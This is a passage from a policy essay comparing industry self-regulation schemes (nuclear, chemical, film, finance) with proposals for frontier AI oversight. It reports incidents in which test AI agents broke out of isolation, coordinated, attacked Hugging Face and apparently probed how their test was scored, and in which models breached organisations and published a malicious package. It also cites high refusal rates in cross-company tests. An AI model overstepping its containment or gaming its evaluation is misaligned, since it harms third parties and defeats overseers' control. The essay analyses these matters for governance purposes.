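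The threat of legislation may persuade firms to sign up but do little to make them keep their commitments. That would reconcile the second result with the history of film and game ratings, which both began under such a threat. Game shops' compliance improved while the Federal Trade Commission was testing them. Short told Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, that activists can do some of this monitoring too. If the finding also holds for reactors, it adds to the concern about the NRC's cut in inspection hours.

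Short and Toffel also found that plants with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through, so a scheme that relies on volunteers' good intentions probably works worst on the firms that most need it. In nuclear power, by contrast, the least reliable reactors improved most after 1979, but their owners had little choice about joining INPO.

### Substitutes for a small membership

An industry with many firms can still regulate itself if a few gatekeepers control access to the market. Many companies publish games, but most of them need a place on one of three consoles or on the shelves of a big chain. The ratings board therefore needs only those few large firms to cooperate, and it hardly matters whether the publishers know or trust one another. This works only while the gatekeepers lose little by refusing a game, which is why loot boxes are harder for the board to deal with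 than violence was.

A statute is a more complete substitute, because in FINRA's case it makes up for both a weak shared fate and a large membership. But a statute can't ensure that a private body looks for the right problems, as the Nasdaq case showed.

The case for an insurer is unproven. NEIL strengthens INPO, but INPO had few members, so we can't tell from the nuclear industry whether an insurer would be enough in an industry with many firms. The brokers' common fund charges by revenue, so a careless firm pays no more than a careful firm of the same size, and the fund can't settle the question either. Trout collects examples of insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and of others that underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-checking. He expects insurance to reduce harm most in catastrophic accidents that don't involve a firm's product, because market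 pressure does less to prevent them. This reasoning applies well to reactor accidents but hardly at all to badly rated films.

Having few members is not enough either. The Center for Offshore Safety had 18, fewer than INPO, but most offshore operators stayed outside it.

### Whether members must not be rivals

A lack of competition among members is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-regulation to work. Ellis thought INPO was hard to copy partly because American utilities barely competed, but airlines, studios, game publishers and brokers compete hard, and their schemes have worked at least in part. WANO was weak even though its members mostly sell power in different countries and so rarely compete.

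Weak competition among members may still matter for peer inspection. INPO and WANO are the only bodies in the table that regularly send one member's engineers to inspect another member's plant, and their members have few commercial secrets to protect from each other. The more competitive industries with some success use hired auditors, full-time examiners or, for films, parents. FINRA and the film board let industry people sit on panels that decide disputes, but only after others have done the inspections.

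Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission in the late 1990s, warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that companies could also use a scheme, often out of public sight, to damage competitors they feared they couldn't beat in the market. He still argued that outdated readings of antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate schemes.

A better fifth condition might be that the misconduct must hurt the other members. Wide Nasdaq spreads, loot boxes and mild ratings for violent films all made money for firms that the self-regulatory schemes relied on. An industry can therefore share a strong interest in preventing one kind of harm and an interest in tolerating another, a difference that is lost when its shared fate is simply called "strong" or "weak".

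### Responsible Care without outside inspection

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s by making Responsible Care a condition of membership.

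The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Each company chose its own goals, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One association board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the code. Expulsion might not have hurt much because, as Nash points out, firms can enjoy many benefits of an association's lobbying without joining.

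King and Lenox tested the programme with data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant its size in the same branch of the industry, so a firm couldn't look clean just because it was small or made a cleaner product.

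Members of Responsible Care cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look very successful. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a test that relied only on the firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members down, and more confident that it hadn't speeded them up. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990.

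The result is evidence against the idea that norms and peer pressure are enough. Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue in *Industry Self-Regulation* that scholars had dismissed self-regulation too early and that an "industrial morality" is one source of its strength. The chemical association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year where good performers could press bad ones to improve, with no measurable benefit for emissions. In *Policing Pollution* (1994), Gunningham had already identified collective action problems in the programme. The 1997 article also examines outside pressure and the role of the state, and the table supports that part of the argument better.

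King and Lenox's explanation fits the fifth condition. Overfishing directly reduces what other fishermen can catch, but one chemical company's pollution hurts the others only by damaging the industry's reputation. A trade association can protect that reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

The record on accidents was better at first. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe earlier research in which members had fewer accidents than comparable non-members between 1988 and 2001, even though their pollution was worse. Members may have worked harder on accidents because explosions make the news and emissions rarely do. Li and colleagues ran a similar test for 1995 to 2010 and no longer found an advantage. They suggest that the advantage was limited to the early years or that the rest of the industry had caught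 up.

### What outside auditors changed

In 1996 the association began sending industry peers to review members' management systems. Two telephone surveys by a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, provide a rough check on the effect. In 1992 the group asked 192 plants in the programme nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the programme required them to make public. About 19 plants answered all nine, according to Li and colleagues. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were able and willing to share the required information. That may be an improvement, but three-quarters were still failing a basic requirement two years after peer reviews began.

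The association then approved mandatory certification by outside auditors in 2002, starting in 2005. Members had to finish the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. This is a useful test of outside inspection, because members' other circumstances stayed much the same when the programme added it.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared accidents at 1,136 members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied emissions at 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on average. An earlier version of the emissions research pointed to a reduction, so the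 result may depend on the method.

The accident result is weaker evidence than it looks, because accidents serious enough to enter the data were rare. The 2014 draft, which used a larger sample, included only 150 accidents in 16 years, about 55 of them at members' plants. At that rate, members would have had about 20 accidents in the six years after 2005. If certification had prevented a third of them, the drop could easily have been indistinguishable from chance.

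King was more optimistic about the reforms, writing that they seemed to have had a positive effect and that members were now more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the research he cited appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it can't have measured the reforms' effects. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care* page still lists outside audits among members' duties. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* reports that more than 150 companies took part in 2023 and that injuries and certain emissions fell, but it doesn't compare participants with companies outside the programme.

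Auditors certified management practices, not lower emissions or fewer accidents. If certification did achieve little, a likely reason is that members faced almost no penalty for failing to comply. As of 2014, the association had never expelled a member for this. In the earlier formula, the auditors raised *p*, but *F* stayed close to zero, so the expected penalty barely rose.

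## Whether frontier AI companies share a fate and are few enough

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, could break into computer systems. The test was meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

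The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

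OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents within a few months, so if both suffered afterwards, each may have suffered because of its own accident. It would be better evidence of shared fate if a careful company lost customers, money or freedom because of a rival's accident.

### Who paid for the breaches

In September, Senator Josh Hawley responded to the Hugging Face attack by opening a Senate investigation aimed at OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so that disclosure can't have prompted the scrutiny of the other companies.

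Customers do not seem to have abandoned the industry. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Its revenue between July and September was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous three months. Growth had slowed, but thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the company's prospectus, attributes this to unpopular models, a strong model from OpenAI and perhaps the season. By that account, Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the same quarter that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

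Customers can also switch easily. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said people had been ready to change platforms when they saw something that worked better. He was talking about quality, not safety. But if customers would also leave a company after an accident, its rivals could gain, as airlines sometimes do after a competitor's crash.

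Investors were not frightened off either. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, the largest such sale on record. In the autumn Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about half a trillion dollars of market value in one day, but Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* attributes the drop to fears about its spending on AI.

Public opinion is the most likely source of harm that all the AI companies would share. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that public fears of AI are rising, and people who fear AI may not care which company's agents did what. The chemical industry had polls showing that most people couldn't tell its companies apart. A similar poll about AI developers would test this better than a general measure of fear.

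### Hostages, or not yet

Akhil Bhardwaj claims that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another". In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published that October, he cites a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and warns that a later incident could shut down an electricity grid or a city's water supply.

Being hostages of each other gave the nuclear utilities in Rees's book a reason to inspect one another. Bhardwaj also describes a company that pushes ahead recklessly and makes its rivals feel they have to follow. Their fates are linked too, but the link gives the rivals a reason to copy the reckless company.

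Victor thinks no incident so far is "probably enough" to inspire serious self-regulation. The evidence up to December 2026 supports him. Three Mile Island set back even utilities with spotless records, but after the summer of 2026 AI companies kept growing, and one raised a record sum.

This only shows that accidents so far have done little harm to rivals. The next one may do more, and a company that expects a disaster to bring harsh laws for everyone has a reason to act before it happens. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic can't remove by itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, because investors can sue over what they leave out. We therefore can't infer from the warning how much Anthropic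 would pay to have its rivals inspected.

The companies do have one large financial tie. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a rival developer, up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, SpaceXAI would stand to lose about $37 billion a year if an accident ruined Anthropic. Anthropic also rents computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI models of their own. These suppliers have a stake in Anthropic's survival, but they also want its customers, so it's hard to say how much they would spend to keep it safe.

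### How an insurer could tie them together

No law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents, as reactor owners must after a very large one.

The courts also link companies' fates, but more weakly. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force. If several developers adopt a cheap precaution, a court may find that a developer without it was negligent. This gives careful companies some influence over careless ones, but only after someone has been harmed and has sued.

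Insurance could tie the companies' fates together more closely. Trout argues that the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The developers would own the mutual, much as utilities own NEIL, so one member's disaster would cost the others money.

Suppose five developers owned such a mutual in equal shares, and one of them caused insured damage of $10 billion. Each would bear $2 billion, which gives the other four a strong reason to want inspections. But the company at fault would also bear only $2 billion. In the earlier formula, the mutual lowers *s*, so it would reduce accidents only if its inspections and charges outweighed this moral hazard.

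Trout sees several reasons why AI developers might take too little care without such an insurer. A young AI company, like a reactor start-up, may ignore damage it could never afford to pay for. Safety research is expensive up front, and rivals can use the results without paying. Developers also face a "winner's curse", in which the company that goes ahead with a risky model tends to be the one that most underestimates the danger. If four out of five developers judge a model too dangerous to build, the fifth may build it anyway, and its judgement is the most likely to be wrong.

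Trout does not expect the mutual to form unless the government requires insurance. He prefers a narrow requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine claims. A company could not meet it through an insurer that it alone owns, because that would add no outside oversight. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

AI developers do not yet have a mutual, and one would also have trouble covering the worst cases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of a catastrophe whose losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. But the reactor owners' pool has a limit too, so an AI mutual could be useful even if it covered only part of the damage.

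### Rivals who want to slow down together

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it withdrew the unconditional promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Rivalry had raised *c*, the amount a company saves by not following the rule, until Anthropic was no longer willing to commit unconditionally.

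Anthropic has since slowed down a little anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

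WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay forgoes as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

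In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations of Claude once it began to improve itself rapidly, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. Safety and security research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides which research counts. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because funds that follow a share index had to buy the stock that day.

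OpenAI described the problem of acting alone more directly. In September, after further accidents with its agents, it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, also published in late November, says the pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that the company was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

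The company proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested measuring capability with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, alongside other tests. OpenAI has published its progress on this measure even though rivals could learn from it. A shared measure would help developers notice when one of them had passed a threshold, if they could trust each other's figures.

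Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu, by contrast, told the *Financial Times* at the end of November that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He said Google would keep people in control as its models help build better ones, but his reported remarks include no offer to slow down. If Google keeps its pace while two rivals wait, it can catch up with them or pass them.

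Rivalry can also spread good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then almost always take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which pushes its rivals to go faster.

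Competition for staff probably works best at encouraging practices that require little sacrifice, and is unlikely to persuade a company to give up half its lead. Amodei seems to accept this, since he still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wants legislation to set the pace for everyone.

Other industries have regulated themselves despite fierce competition, so rivalry alone does not rule out self-regulation in AI. Whether companies profit from the misconduct matters more. An AI company gains almost nothing when its agents break into someone else's computers, and its rivals have no reason to defend it. But every developer hopes to profit from building agents quickly, as the Nasdaq dealers all profited from wide spreads. An industry body could therefore probably agree on how to contain agents during tests long before it agreed on how fast to build them.

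### Three leaders, and the developers behind them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the three companies at the frontier at the end of November 2026. The number changes quickly. In August the analysis firm SemiAnalysis dropped Google DeepMind from its list of frontier laboratories, but new models had brought Google back by November. Meta and SpaceXAI are the other large American contenders. These five and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September.

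Five companies is a small number compared with INPO's 22 members, but it may still be too many for them to behave well without inspectors. If the earlier example had five equal firms instead of ten, a firm that cheated would bear $2 million of the damage and still come out $1 million ahead. With three firms, it would lose money. So if Meta and SpaceXAI caught up, inspection would become more important, though five companies could still agree on rules far more easily than brokers could.

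The cost of competing should keep the number of frontier companies low for a while. Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. But Victor warns that if the companies wait too long to organise, they may face more new firms, in China and elsewhere, that have learned to work at the frontier.

Several Chinese developers are already close behind, and many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. In late September, Anthropic's best model scored 58 on an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, claimed 46.3 for its new open-weight model, ahead of 45 and 44 for two other Chinese models.

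| Developer | Model | Can anyone download it? | Index score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 58 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | No | 53 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Yes | 46.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Yes | 45 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Yes | 44 |

A gap of about 12 points doesn't convert directly into months, because models do not gain points at a steady rate. Amodei, who has a strong interest in the race, estimated that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If he is right, by the end of 2027 developers outside an American self-regulatory body could match what its members can build now.

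An American body would still cover the most dangerous part of the work, because new abilities usually appear first in its members' models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so no rule for Chinese developers would have stopped them. The body could make similar accidents less likely even if nobody else joined.

It would do much less about misuse. If the members agreed to block requests for help with cyberattacks, a criminal who was refused could wait for an open-weight model with the same ability, download it and strip out its safeguards. The developer couldn't recall the model or see what the criminal did with it. The American rule would give others at most about a year to repair weak systems. Meta also released an open-weight model in August, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese developers.

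Outsiders also limit how far the members can slow down. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of Amodei's estimated lead over China. If American companies each trained two frontier models a year and waited 90 days after each one, as he proposes the law require, they would lose six months of progress a year, assuming every day of waiting delayed the next model by a day. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with older models in the meantime. Still, a body that set a much slower pace would soon need Chinese developers to accept it too.

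Victor suggests starting with the big firms that operate in the United States and then expanding, much as nuclear operators did with INPO and then WANO. A disaster caused by a Chinese or open-weight model could turn the American public against every AI company, including those that had followed all the rules of an industry body the model's developer never joined.

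## Whether frontier AI has peer inspection and a government behind it

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests.

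This was close to peer inspection, since a rival's researchers looked for faults and told the public what they found. But neither company had to fix anything. The tests also examined finished models, not how each company works. The breaches of 2026 happened while developers were running tests that failed to contain their agents, and a rival probing a released model could not have foreseen that. An INPO team spends much of its time watching people do their jobs, so a similar team at OpenAI might have asked who had checked that the test was isolated.

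### Inspectors the companies choose

Most outside checks come from specialists such as METR and from government institutes. Under the usual terms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company decides whether to grant access, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the arrangement covers a single release.

These evaluators resemble credit-rating agencies more than FINRA does, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can choose a different evaluator for its next model. Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs the developer's permission to do its work.

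In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. In early August 2026, the Trump administration set up a process for evaluating new models, but Le360 (2026), a Moroccan news site, reported in September that the process was voluntary and that the administration had not explained how it worked. People in the industry doubt CAISI has the money and expertise to examine the most complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

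Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum. An agreement its members signed in 2025 lets them tell one another about weaknesses in their models, outside threats and worrying new abilities. This resembles INPO's event reports, but INPO also sends evaluators to check that each plant has acted on the most serious reports, and the Forum has no such inspectors.

The newest arrangement goes further by giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Amodei promised this for Anthropic on 12 September 2026, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. An evaluator inside the company could watch staff set up a dangerous test, much as the NRC's resident inspectors watch a plant from day to day. But Anthropic imposed this commitment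 on itself, and it has already withdrawn an unconditional promise to pause development.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Access | What the public learns | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic tests, 2025 | The two companies | Released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Both sets of findings | The developer decides |
| Outside evaluators | Usually the developer | Agreed for each release | Depends on the agreement | The developer decides |
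| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody inspects | Whatever members share | Little of what members exchange | Each member decides |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Similar to an employee's | Depends on the terms | The developer decides |
| INPO evaluation | INPO | The plant, its staff and its records | Almost nothing | Poor grade, pressure from other chief executives, higher premium |

AI developers disclose more than nuclear utilities do. METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack, while INPO keeps even its grades secret. INPO's advantage is that the plant doesn't pick the inspection team and can't stop it from returning. INPO also tells the insurer what the team found.

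An inspector also needs staff to speak openly. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* (2026). This is their side of a dispute, but colleagues who believe them may tell an evaluator less.

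Companies may also grow wary of evaluators who could be forced to testify against them. The Federal Trade Commission plans to compel testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR in its investigation, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the large developers. The NRC eased a similar worry by agreeing to be more lenient about violations that INPO found. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement with the FTC.

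### The planned Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved itself.

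Hassabis wanted the industry to pay most of the cost, because the body would need expensive computing power and would have to compete for the best engineers. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-model community. He also thought it could coordinate a slowdown if understanding of the risks fell behind the technology.

The White House considered a similar plan, and officials drafted an executive order. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, and the draft stalled. The administration then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. This account comes from 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays a report by the technology publication The Information that cites anonymous sources.

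The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was still a plan in early December.

The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify what companies must do to keep their existing safety promises, which would help auditors because many of those promises are vague. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI.

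The group had discussed well-known people for senior posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and AI advisers to the Trump and Biden administrations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. Some people on the list had not yet heard from the companies. If Barnes took the post, METR would gain influence over the standards but might find it harder to criticise the body that set them.

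Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. That omission matters more than the choice of chief executive. Andrew Tuch, a law professor, told Le360 that Congress or the SEC backed every text that governs FINRA. The Authority would have FINRA's structure but not its legal powers, so a member that disliked a finding could resign.

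Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first evaluations, though the Authority might cover them once their models passed an ability threshold. It's hard to see how the Authority could cover a company that refused to join. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and says each company should be responsible for its own products.

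### A cartel, or too weak to matter

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but wrote in a post quoted in eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) that he disputes who writes them and whose interests they protect.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that a company with one family of models can afford audits, but firms that build many small custom models can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that safety advocates warn small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

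Gomez and Sacks both have interests here, since Cohere competes with the three companies and Sacks's administration opposes most regulation, but their concern is reasonable. A threshold based on ability would exempt most small developers, but the Authority would set it, and its founders could choose one that hurt a rival. Hassabis's independent board members would help only if they outnumbered the companies' representatives, as public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

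Senator Bernie Sanders thinks the plan is too weak. He wants binding international rules and says the industry's leaders can't be trusted to honour voluntary ones. He and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026).

Industry leaders have moved closer to Sanders's position. Hassabis presented the body he proposed as a starting point for international standards. Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was no path forward without regulation. Amodei and Sanders both believe that voluntary rules are not enough, but they still disagree about what the law should require, because Amodei rejects a ban.

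The argument for starting privately is that the three companies could begin while Congress is still debating. Video game publishers did this in 1994, but they were under pressure from large retailers ready to refuse unrated games and from a Senate bill they wanted to stop.

### What competitors may agree on

A lawsuit reported on 21 September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs say could harm paying subscribers (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Sacks has warned of an AI cartel and told companies that want to slow down to do so individually. Amodei's six-week delay was consistent with that advice, whether or not he intended it to be.

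Current and former antitrust enforcers mostly doubt that AI companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their views. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, argued that no exemption is needed because the law doesn't prohibit genuine safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now leads that enforcement, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

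The article suggests building on a 2014 statement in which the two agencies told companies that they could usually share technical details of cyberattacks, such as the signs of a particular intrusion, without breaking antitrust law. The statement did not cover prices, output or business plans. An AI company could therefore probably warn a rival that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards. The statement gives much less assurance to companies that want to agree on release dates or on how fast to train models.

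A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff also introduced a bill in July that would exempt the sharing of threat information, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse.

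Le360, however, reports that even a wholly private body would need a law to protect it from accusations of collusion. Both sides may be right about different parts of the plan. The Authority could write a standard for isolating tests under existing law, but coordinating the slowdown Hassabis had in mind would be a serious risk.

Penalties raise the same problem. Developers rent computing power from a few large companies, which could refuse to serve any developer that the Authority expelled. If the Authority organised the refusals, they would look like a boycott, which the 1994 video game bill would not have exempted either. Each supplier could instead refuse on its own, as shops did with unrated games, but a supplier such as SpaceXAI would give up far more revenue than a shop did.

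### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed a 308-word accord with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the United States would stick to self-regulation for these companies.

Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to check the company's work, submit to an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. AI Central points out that the accord uses "should" throughout, names no auditors and sets no penalty, and argues that the companies already did most of these things.

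The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and met the companies on 3 December to set some. CNA (2026) reports the following dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for stopping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
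- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

With these dates, outsiders can at least tell if a company has done nothing. In January, for example, they will be able to ask who Meta's auditor is. The first deadline covers containing agents, which the companies have little reason to resist.

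The auditors are a weaker point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, but the question is a good one. Each company hires its auditor, as offshore oil operators do. Outside auditors had no clear effect on Responsible Care, where members faced almost no consequences for a bad result.

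The Standards Authority could accredit the accord's auditors, and the White House could then ask signatories to use only those auditors. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, so it covers them even if the Authority does not. However, Meta might object to letting three competitors decide who is qualified to inspect it.

The larger problem is that the government has given the companies little reason to fear anything worse than self-regulation. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September and has argued that strict rules would help China catch up. His administration cancelled an earlier requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

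Film studios and game publishers feared a law, and INPO's founders could expect a stricter regulator. AI developers face a president who has spoken against binding limits, although some developers are asking for them. The closest thing to a federal threat is the FTC's investigation, which could lead to penalties under existing law for past conduct. But a developer would not break the law merely by leaving a private self-regulatory body.

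### State and European law

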